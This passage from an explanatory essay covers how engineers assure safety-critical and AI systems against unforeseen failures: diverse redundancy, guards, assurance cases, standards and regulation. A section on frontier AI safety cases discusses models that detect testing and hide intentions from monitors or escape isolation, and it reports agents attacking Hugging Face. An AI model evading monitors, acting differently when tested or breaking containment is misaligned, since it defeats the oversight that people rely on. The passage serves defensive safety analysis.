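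This design protects against many failures to recognise a solid object. If someone crosses the road in a carnival costume unlike anything in the training data, the laser pulses still hit the costume, so the main system has no distant readings to submit for that part of the lane. But the sensors and brakes still have to work, and the monitor's rules have to be correct. A mirrored panel might deflect the pulses and make the road look clear. Even genuine readings from an empty lane don't indicate whether a child is about to run into it.

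### Why separately written programs fail together

Another way to protect against unknown mistakes is to have different people write several programs for the same job. In N-version programming, the programs run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. If two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and checked the results against a program they had already tested extensively.

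Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. In the most extreme cases, eight programs failed on the same test. On all 323 tests that one program from Virginia failed, a particular program from California failed too, although the California program failed on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall. If their failures were independent, the two would be expected to fail together less than once in a million tests.

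The programmers had been told not to discuss the work, but some made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that two programs can fail together even without an identical mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program's overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If their failures on any given hard input are independent, both fail on it with probability 1 in 100, so they fail together on 1 in 10,000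 of all inputs. That is a hundred times the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

Unforeseen situations are likely to be among the hard ones. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi. They doubt that any set of tests would have included this. If no tests include a situation like this, several separately developed perception systems could all get it wrong.

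Still, two programs that fail together on 1 input in 10,000 are ten times better than one that fails on 1 in 1,000. Knight and Leveson also stress that their experiment concerned a single problem and doesn't show that N-version programming never works. Littlewood and Rushby report that the diverse flight control systems in Airbus aircraft have seen very heavy use, apparently without a critical failure where diversity was in place. It remains difficult to estimate the benefit for a particular system. More fundamental differences may help. For example, nuclear protection systems can measure temperature in one channel and pressure in another, so that a misleading reading of one need not affect the other.

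Writing several programs used to be expensive, which discouraged use of the method, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people are experimenting with the method again. If the same model writes every version, though, the versions may reflect the same misunderstandings, much as the students' programs did.

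### A backup that may have no faults

Failures of two channels are easier to combine when one channel is simple enough that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed their method partly because of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is perfect. The second is hard-wired and much simpler, and either can shut down the reactor on its own.

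Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B contains any relevant fault. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that a faulty B fails every time A does. The limit is then

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Multiplying is justified because B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the next demand is. A hard demand may make A more likely to fail, but it doesn't make B more likely to contain a fault. This reasoning would not work if pB were B's failure rate.

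If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B has a fault, the limit is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. This protects against unanticipated errors in A because, if B is perfect, it works correctly whatever caused A to fail.

The result holds only if the channels share as little equipment as possible and either one can put the system in a safe state. B must also never violate the actual safety requirement, so proving that it meets its specification isn't enough if the specification is wrong. If final testing reveals even one fault in B, the claim that B is perfect fails and the channel has to be replaced.

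The assessor's beliefs about the two channels may also be linked. If A fails in a test because the engineers misunderstood the job, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that a common cause makes both channels useless:

P(system fails) ≤ C + pA × pB

They set C at 10⁻⁵, which raises the limit in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Reducing both pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ would make their product 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. C accounts for any danger that the whole project overlooked, but its value is a cautious convention from British nuclear regulation rather than a measurement.

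Littlewood and Rushby also describe a method that keeps the assessor's doubts separate. If she is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is, her doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so she can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the original result to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

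### When stopping is dangerous

A backup that can only stop the system needs a safe state to put it in. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. A train can usually wait at a red signal. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs controlling the flaps and slats disconnected the system. This was acceptable only because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. When no alternative exists, as with Ariane 5's guidance, the system has to keep working even while it is partly wrong.

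Safe states can also take work to reach and maintain. Bloomfield and Rushby note that shutting down a reactor completely can involve both automatic systems and expert operators. Nuclear plants therefore have an intermediate system that is designed to bring the reactor back within safe limits while it keeps running, so operators rarely need the full shutdown. Similarly, the parcel robot could slow to walking pace when its sensor readings conflict, and stop only if that doesn't help.

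Needless stops can also do harm. Suppose somebody climbs onto the depot's belt once a year, and the existing safety system fails to stop it one time in 1,000. A backup that lowers this to one time in 50,000 prevents about one missed stop every 1,000 years. If the backup also stops the belt needlessly twice a year, it causes about 2,000 needless stops for every missed stop it prevents. This may be fine for a belt, but if one needless stop in 1,000 caused a serious crash, as it might in a car on a motorway, a backup with the same figures would cause about two crashes for each one it prevented.

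Designers who suppress false alarms risk suppressing real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the aircraft had two fuel-control computers and used whichever seemed to be working better. The selected computer worked out the right commands but couldn't send them to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had better data. The investigators recommended letting the separate device trigger a warning at any time.

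The case also shows what a guard should check. Critical software usually meets its written requirements, but the requirements themselves can be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend that the guard check conditions that matter for the safety of the whole system, such as whether the tanks feeding the engines contain enough fuel. This can reveal a problem even if every component seems to be working as specified.

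### Handing over to a person

The A340's crew found the empty tanks, declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. They had been involved throughout, two engines were still running, and they had time to find out what was wrong. People can be very useful in such circumstances because they can work out what a situation means even if no procedure covers it.

Jackson and colleagues consider handing control to a human driver problematic because people's attention declines when they monitor something for a long time. If a car travelling at 30 metres a second alerts its driver, and the driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, the car covers 150 metres before the driver can respond sensibly, so an emergency that develops within two seconds needs an automatic response.

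A more reliable machine can be harder to supervise, because a person who has to step in once every three years rather than once a week gets little practice and may have forgotten what to do. The rare cases that remain are also probably the most difficult. The machine must also detect that it needs help, which brings back the problem of recognising unfamiliar situations. Human takeover therefore works best when the system can first reach a state that stays safe for several minutes. For example, a robot can park and wait for a member of staff, as long as it doesn't block a fire exit.

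### Guarding an AI component or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to make a system with AI components safe. One is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards that engineers fully understand. The other is to show that the AI itself is trustworthy, through careful training, testing and analysis. They mostly favour guards but accept that many systems need both.

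Bloomfield and Rushby argue for guards because they think engineers can't yet understand machine-learning components well enough to assure them directly. If a guard can detect the dangerous result, engineers don't need to predict how the AI will go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe an argument that how a car got into danger may not matter, since in the last second before a collision the only useful responses are essentially braking or swerving.

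But simple guards often intervene crudely or miss important hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A collision guard also wouldn't detect that a taxi was blocking a fire engine. Better perception could detect dangers earlier and allow a gentler response, but it would usually rely on machine learning, so somebody would still have to assure the AI.

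Several research groups try to do this by listing the requirements and hazards for an AI component and then collecting training data to cover them. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this as good practice but don't think it can yet provide strong assurance. Like tests with chosen disturbances, this approach can directly cover only hazards that somebody has thought of.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a compromise with several layers. Suppose the main system detects a cardboard box on the road and plans to drive over it. A simple emergency guard couldn't identify the box, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety system with its own AI perception could treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes earlier. Nobody has to prove that this middle layer is extremely reliable, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby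 also suggest having different emergency guards for different conditions, such as dense traffic and motorways, with a reliable detector to choose between them.

Guards are harder to design for general-purpose language models, because developers don't know everything people will use them for. A company that offers a model only for medical advice can block requests for help with hacking or chemical weapons without predicting how the model might respond. A general assistant needs a guard that can recognise harm in almost any subject, and that guard will probably have to use AI itself.

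## What do assurance cases, standards and regulators ask about unforeseen failures?

A depot manager may have test results for the sorting machine, a proof about its arm and a backup that stops the belt, but she still has to decide whether together they are enough. In many safety-critical industries, developers write down the reasoning for such a decision in an assurance case. Following an international standard, Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, define an assurance case as a document that an outsider can audit, containing a top-level claim, an argument for it, and the evidence and assumptions behind that argument. If the claim concerns safety, people usually call the document a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument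 that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

In the older method, engineers work out a safety integrity level for each function and look up the measures it requires in a table graded by risk. Adler and Klaes doubt that this can work for machine learning. The standards' numerical targets cover only random hardware faults, so nobody has stated how effective the software measures must be. At the strictest level, the target is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, whereas ordinary classifiers misclassify between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs.

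A table also leaves out why its measures are sufficient. The committee that wrote it may have been thinking of simple safety functions in a closed factory. An auditor who ticks off every measure for a robot in an open yard may not notice that cyclists cross its path. In an assurance case, the developer has to state why the measures are sufficient, so critics can challenge the reasoning.

### A case for the sorting machine

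Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, work through a case based on random tests, of a kind that some nuclear engineers use. A similar case for the sorting machine might claim that it misdirects at most 1 parcel in 1,000 at this depot, with 95% confidence. Four smaller claims would support this:

- The machine sorted 3,000 parcels in succession without a failure.
- The inspector at the chutes recognises a misdirected parcel.
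- The depot has installed the same software that the supplier tested.
- The tested conditions represent use.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as a test log or a trial in which somebody plants misdirected parcels for the inspector to find. If the first claim were only that the machine "passed 3,000 tests", it would be true of almost any machine that ran for long enough, however many tests the machine failed in between.

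Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to imply the larger one, not just make it plausible. This requires a further claim that nothing else could make the test misleading. An unanticipated error can easily go unnoticed here. The supplier can support the claim with a study of how tests go wrong, but such a study is never certain to be complete. Early in a project, Bloomfield and Rushby would let the developer write "something missing here" in place of this claim, as a reminder of the gap.

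A defeater is anything that would break the argument in an assurance case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because the inspector was on a break for half of the test. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a crate of misdirected parcels behind the machine. In Assurance 2.0, developers search for defeaters throughout the project and record each one with their answer to it, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards.

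Small doubts about individual claims add up. If the four claims are independent and the assessor is 95% confident in each, she is only 81% confident in all four together. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 15 to 25 claims, each held with "high" confidence, might support only "medium" confidence in the whole. It therefore makes sense to start with the weakest claim, which for this machine is that the tested conditions represent actual use.

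### Answering one doubt

Suppose the supplier makes that claim testable by restating it as "at most 1 parcel in 1,000 is of a kind we didn't test". As evidence, it offers a signed checklist showing that the depot is indoors, runs its belt below two metres a second and accepts only printed labels.

Bloomfield and Rushby would ask how likely this evidence would be if the claim were false. They describe a popular measure of the weight of evidence e for a claim c:

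weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. The depot would pass the checklist with or without a daily load of foil bags, so the two probabilities are equal and the weight is zero.

A random sample from the belt would be better. Suppose staff examine 2,000 parcels and find only tested kinds. If 1 parcel in 10,000 is of an untested kind, the chance of this result is 82%. If the true share is just above 1 in 1,000, so that the claim is barely false, the chance is about 14%. The weight is then (0.82 − 0.14)/(0.82 + 0.14), or about 0.7. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on such judgements, and the 1 in 10,000 is invented, but even a rough comparison shows that the sample is worth having, unlike the checklist.

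If the manager hears that a clothing retailer will switch to foil bags next month, she has a rebutting defeater that no sample taken this month can remove. The supplier could test 3,000 foil bags, send every foil bag to staff, or exclude foil bags from the claim. Excluding them would restore the argument, but the depot would still have to sort the same bags.

Bloomfield and Rushby set a very high standard for the finished case. Its authors must be sure they have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They can accept a remaining doubt after examining it and making a conscious decision about it, but the case fails the standard if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. A developer can work towards this standard, but it's hard to see how anyone could show that a system in an open environment has met it.

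### Known and unknown hazards on the road

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, is a widely used standard that deals directly with unknown dangers. It covers hazards that arise because the specification was inadequate or the system didn't perform well enough. For example, a car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, because its camera can't make out a pale lorry against a bright sky. The standard gives developers an argument framework and guidance on suitable measures. The best-known automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, concerns malfunctions instead, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake.

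The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. An ISO draft labels the unknown, hazardous scenarios Area 3. The examples in the next table are known only in hindsight, since nobody can list an unknown scenario in advance.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a parked bus in daylight | Area 2: low sun behind a traffic light |
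| Unknown | Area 4: someone in a carnival costume on the pavement | Area 3: another car throws a pedestrian into the vehicle's path |

Developers shrink Area 2 by improving the car or by restricting where and when it drives, until the known scenarios are no longer hazardous. To shrink Area 3, they search for the unknown scenarios in it, for example by driving on varied routes, simulating unusual combinations of events and studying crashes. A scenario they find moves into Area 2, where they can work on it. They can also make some unknown scenarios harmless without finding them, for instance with a guard that brakes for any solid object.

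They then have to judge how much danger remains. ISO (2022) has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios, each of which includes an evaluation of the residual risk. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from ASAM, an association that develops standards for the car industry, summarises the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones. Developers therefore have to show that cars will rarely enter Area 3, but they don't have to list every scenario in it.

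Developers have to estimate that likelihood using methods with familiar limits. If test drivers cover 100,000 representative kilometres without meeting a new hazardous scenario, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 such scenarios per 100,000 km, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the drivers would have recognised a hazardous scenario even if it ended harmlessly. ISO also leaves developers to propose and justify what counts as "sufficiently low".

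### Watching for a false assumption

A safety case can become false after a system enters service, so its owners need to keep checking it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes this a central requirement. The developer must write a safety case and attach safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means that a particular claim is false or in serious doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

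The depot could apply the idea to the claim that at most 1 parcel in 1,000 is of an untested kind. Every day, staff would pull 1,000 parcels off the belt at random and count those that don't match any kind on the supplier's test list. If they found five or more, the depot would send every parcel of the new kinds to staff from the next morning, and the supplier would have to test those kinds before the machine could sort them.

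If the true share is exactly 1 in 1,000, the staff would find one such parcel a day on average and would reach the alarm threshold of five by chance about once in 270 days. If foil bags suddenly made up 1% of the traffic, there would be a 97% chance of an alarm on the first day. At 0.2%, the claim would also be false, but the chance of an alarm would be only about 5% a day, so the alarm would take nearly three weeks on average. A threshold of three would catch this sooner but would raise a false alarm about every 12 days.

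The indicator is useful against surprises because staff only need to see that a parcel isn't on the list, and nobody has to have thought of foil beforehand. A count of misdirected parcels would be a good second indicator, though it rises only after something has gone wrong. Neither would have warned San Francisco about Waymo's overloaded remote staff, since neither measures how requests for help build up. Somebody would first have had to write down the assumption that requests arrive a few at a time, and then track the peak number waiting.

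Indicators also suit gradual deployment, where confidence comes from a safe early record, because they can provide a reason to stop expanding before the first serious failure.

### From an aircraft's safety target to a model's allowed error

A developer can't argue that a model is good enough until somebody has decided what "good enough" means for it. Aviation has targets for whole functions, but its software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead prescribe how carefully people must develop the code. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive a limit for a neural network from a target for the aircraft.

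Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai takes the share for signs that the network fails to report, 4 in 10,000 per flight, from an earlier safety assessment. An average flight involves two such signs, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

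As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 pictures, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more pictures. If failures on different pictures are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of this:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here p is the chance of failure on a single picture, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. The target of 2 in 10,000 corresponds to a p of about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the network misses one picture in ten, but the system misses only one sign in 20,000.

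The result depends heavily on the failures being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they aren't. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, with the reaction time and braking he assumes, a pilot warned about a sign 85 metres ahead has little more than a second to spare, so the system must take all 12 pictures in that time. If the sun shines into the camera for one picture, it probably does for all of them. The next table compares independent failures with the opposite extreme, in which the network fails on all 12 pictures or none.

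| Failures per picture | Signs missed per 10,000, independent failures | Signs missed per 10,000, shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 500 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 12.4% | 2 | 1,240 |
| 20% | 39 | 2,000 |

If the network missed the permitted 10% of pictures and its failures were fully shared across the pictures of each sign, the system would miss signs at 500 times the target rate. Pai replies that he uses independence only to set the requirements, and that engineers must check them with realistic sequences of pictures. This works if they also check the requirement for whole signs, which by the rule of three would take 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss. Testing the network on single pictures is much easier to arrange, since Pai's method requires about 26,400 independent pictures, but passing that test wouldn't show that the system meets the target.

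Pai also argues that, from a safety standpoint, failures on distorted or abnormal inputs result from an inadequate description of the operational design domain and of how often each input occurs in it. Machine-learning researchers usually treat these failures as separate from ordinary mistakes, but aviation already treats a lack of robustness in conventional software as a fault in the requirements. Pai therefore wants developers to include abnormal and extreme inputs in the domain. He also proposes splitting the permitted error into one part for failures of robustness and one for everything else, but leaves the details for later work.

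On this view, the supplier of the sorting machine couldn't dismiss the foil bags as abnormal parcels outside the test. The certificate covered them, so the description of the domain was incomplete and the supplier would have to correct it. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, and it prevents a developer from reporting a low error rate on clean pictures while disclaiming responsibility for glare. But the team can reserve part of the permitted error for abnormal inputs only if it can estimate how often they occur and how often the system fails on them. For an input that nobody has considered, the method identifies the gap after the failure.

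Pai's limits are also somewhat optimistic, as he says himself, because he leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs.

### What the law requires

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary standards. A company must follow them only if a contract or regulation requires it, though a court might treat them as evidence of good practice.

UN Regulation No. 157, which is binding in the European Union, Japan and other countries that have adopted it, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's continuous attention. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", so this duty does not cover a collision that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen. For fully automated vehicles, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, operate a safety management system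 and report on their vehicles in service. It gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion. To demonstrate that rate from driving data alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and since 2021 the federal safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. States can impose their own restrictions, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from its freeways.

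Aviation's binding rules apply to machine learning, though they weren't written for it. American airworthiness rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, whatever technology the equipment uses. The regulators' documents on machine learning itself are guidance or proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications. The American regulator's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans. Pai expects regulators to require developers to link a model's performance to the aircraft's safety targets, but says that EASA's existing guidance doesn't explain how. The industry committees writing a common standard had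 not yet published it when he wrote.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty concerning unforeseen errors. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It doesn't limit resilience to foreseen errors, whereas Article 9, on risk management, refers to known and reasonably foreseeable risks. However, neither "appropriate" nor "as resilient as possible" sets a numerical target. Article 15 also mentions technical redundancy, including backups, as one way to achieve robustness, but a backup like the one in the UK flight-plan system would add little protection against a design fault.

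These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Even then, Article 15 mostly won't cover cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own sectors' rules. EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write those rules.

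The depot's mobile robot falls under European machinery law. According to Adler and Klaes, the Machinery Directive requires that a software fault in the control system should not lead to a hazardous situation. But the supporting standards assume conventional programming, so a manufacturer who relies on machine learning for a safety function can hardly use them to show compliance. Adler and Klaes propose accepting an assurance case instead. In one of their examples, an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, and the case has to state the assumption that clothing doesn't hide that heat. The operator could then restrict what people wear near the robot.

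### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose models have begun to adopt the same format. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If so, a safety case for one model gives limited evidence that the next is safe, much as a good record on Ariane 4 gave limited evidence about Ariane 5.

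OpenAI's proposed measures mostly try to limit what a misbehaving model can do, whatever its reasons. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* groups them into alignment training, containment and monitoring. The measures include stronger isolation of the computers running the models, records that nobody can alter, and a live monitor that can pause a run before harm occurs. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set limits at which training stops. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is another case in which test results would be a poor guide to behaviour in use.

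Other measures concern people. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, each with the power to veto the run. Those in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The automatic pause is a sensible default because staff may misunderstand an alert or never see it. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only this type of training, not the use of finished models.

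In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. To guard against unforeseen failures, OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. It says a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face showed that isolation alone isn't enough. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out.

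Like a guard, these layers can work even if nobody predicted why a model would misbehave, but they can also fail together. If four layers each miss one dangerous action in ten and their failures are independent, together they would miss one in 10,000. But a model that can detect when it is being observed might both pass the alignment tests and hide its intentions from the monitor. If this happened in one dangerous case in 100, the other two layers would miss about one in 100 of those, and the combined rate would roughly double, to about two in 10,000. If such a model could also escape its isolated environment, the rate would rise much more. OpenAI tests how well monitors detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which could help to estimate how often the layers fail together. The post doesn't give a failure rate for the layers combined.

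Most of this is company policy, but some duties are legally binding. The EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both laws. Its risk assessments apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. Neither law requires a developer to prove that a model will behave safely in untested situations.

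### Do assurance cases find what is missing?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may not look very hard for hazards that would show it isn't.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The aircraft did have a safety case, finished the year before, but the people who prepared it widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. That assumption discouraged them from searching for the danger that the flying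 record had not revealed.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but say that their reviews are usually occasional and mostly happen near the end. They propose making doubt part of the daily work by recording defeaters and asking whether each piece of evidence would look the same if the claim were false. They also suggest that a separate team could write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. This is easier than making the case for safety, since the team needs only one strong defeater.

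These methods should help most when the relevant facts are already available. A countercase team reading the Ariane 5 documents might well have asked whether Ariane 4's velocity limits still applied. The methods probably help less when nobody on either team thinks of the possible failure, although people with different backgrounds will at least miss different things. Haddon-Cave's findings don't show that safety cases make things worse. The same people might have overlooked the fire risk if they had used a checklist, and the written case at least let an inquiry find where the reasoning had failed.

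There is little controlled evidence on whether these methods work. Bloomfield and Rushby said in 2020 that they had used the ideas with some success in training engineers and managers, and planned to evaluate them in industrial projects. Adler and Klaes discussed their proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, insurers and standards bodies, which can show whether people find it useful but not how many hazards it reveals. There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole case. Graydon and Holloway, whose work Bloomfield and Rushby cite, examined 12 methods for doing this and got implausible results from every one by altering the methods' own examples.

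A direct test would use old systems whose hazards were discovered only in service. Several teams would receive the documents that existed before the first accident. Some would write an ordinary safety case, some would add a countercase, and others would use only a standard hazard checklist. The researchers would count how many of those hazards each team identified and how many false alarms it raised. They would have to choose obscure systems, because an engineer who recognised the Nimrod or Ariane 5 would already know where to look.

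## When is it reasonable to trust an algorithm beyond what it was tested for?

A learner driver can get a licence without an assurance case. She answers some written questions and drives round her neighbourhood with an examiner for about an hour. She may then drive alone through fog, roadworks and floods that the test never included. Like the sorting machine's certificate, the test establishes only a minimum, yet most people don't think it reckless to give her a licence. If they are right, a similar argument might justify trusting an algorithm outside its tests.

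Trusting an algorithm beyond what it was tested for means more than relying on its measured success rate. The depot manager relies on the measured rate when she expects about 1 parcel in 1,000 to be missorted and keeps a clerk to deal with the complaints. This is reasonable as long as new parcels resemble the tested ones. But to let the machine sort foil bags unwatched, she needs a reason to believe that whatever made it succeed on cardboard will also work on foil.

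Philosophers often use "trust" in a richer sense. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) reviews accounts in which trusting people means presuming their goodwill, or trusting them and being trusted in return. Neither account suits present-day AI. Thi Nguyen instead describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who no longer thinks about the rope. People can have that attitude toward a machine, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that those who deploy or regulate AI have no right to stop questioning it. The depot manager can ignore goodwill and ask only what evidence she has about unfamiliar parcels.

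### Why an hour's driving is enough for a person

Taken alone, a driving test is very weak evidence that someone drives safely. By the rule of three, an hour without a crash shows only that the candidate crashes fewer than three times an hour, with 95% confidence. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post about testing driverless cars, estimates that the average person has an accident reported to the police once every 40 to 50 years. At an hour's driving a day, that is about once in 16,000 hours. The upper limit from the test is therefore nearly 50,000 times the average person's accident rate. An examiner also notices hesitation and near misses, but these can hardly make up for such a large difference.

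What closes it is knowledge about people. Gavran, in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, writes that we trust candidates because they passed and because they are human. The full inference goes roughly like this:

1. The candidate handled ordinary traffic during the test.
2. She sees, learns and understands the world much as other people do. Nobody has to teach her that a child may follow a ball into the road.
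3. She wants to get home unhurt, so she will slow down when something confuses her.
4. Millions of similar people have passed the same test, and most of them coped with the surprises they met later.
5. She will therefore probably cope too.

The law protects the second and third steps separately from the driving test. A 12-year-old who drives perfectly can't get a licence, and an adult can lose one because of failing eyesight or drinking. The conclusion is also modest. New drivers crash more often than experienced ones, and society accepts this because nobody knows how drivers could gain experience without going through a risky phase.

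An incident on a San Francisco freeway on 6 November 2026 suggests how much depends on those two steps. Highway Patrol officers were conducting a traffic break, in which a patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the vehicles behind. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a video shows a Waymo car trying to get past them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes his first traffic break after moving to California. He had never heard of the practice and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He had no rule for the situation, only a general idea of what police officers with flashing lights are likely to want. This is one driver's story, and drivers who misjudged their first traffic break are less likely to write about it.

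### Which steps hold for an algorithm?

The first step is easy to justify, because testers can demand far more of a machine than of a teenager. In Fortune (2024), Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, called for a national driver's test that would set minimum standards of basic skill. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) proposed giving human drivers and driving software the same scenarios many times and comparing the results. Both tests would strengthen the first step without showing that success in the tested scenarios carries over to others.

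The second step is meant to do that, but it is doubtful for machine learning. Copies of an image classifier with equal scores can behave very differently on distorted pictures, so we can't tell from a good score what a system has learned. Sivak, a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, went further and said that a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or doesn't, so experience elsewhere doesn't help. This seems too strong for software that learns, because many classifiers that did better on familiar pictures also did better on unfamiliar ones, though this relation didn't always hold.

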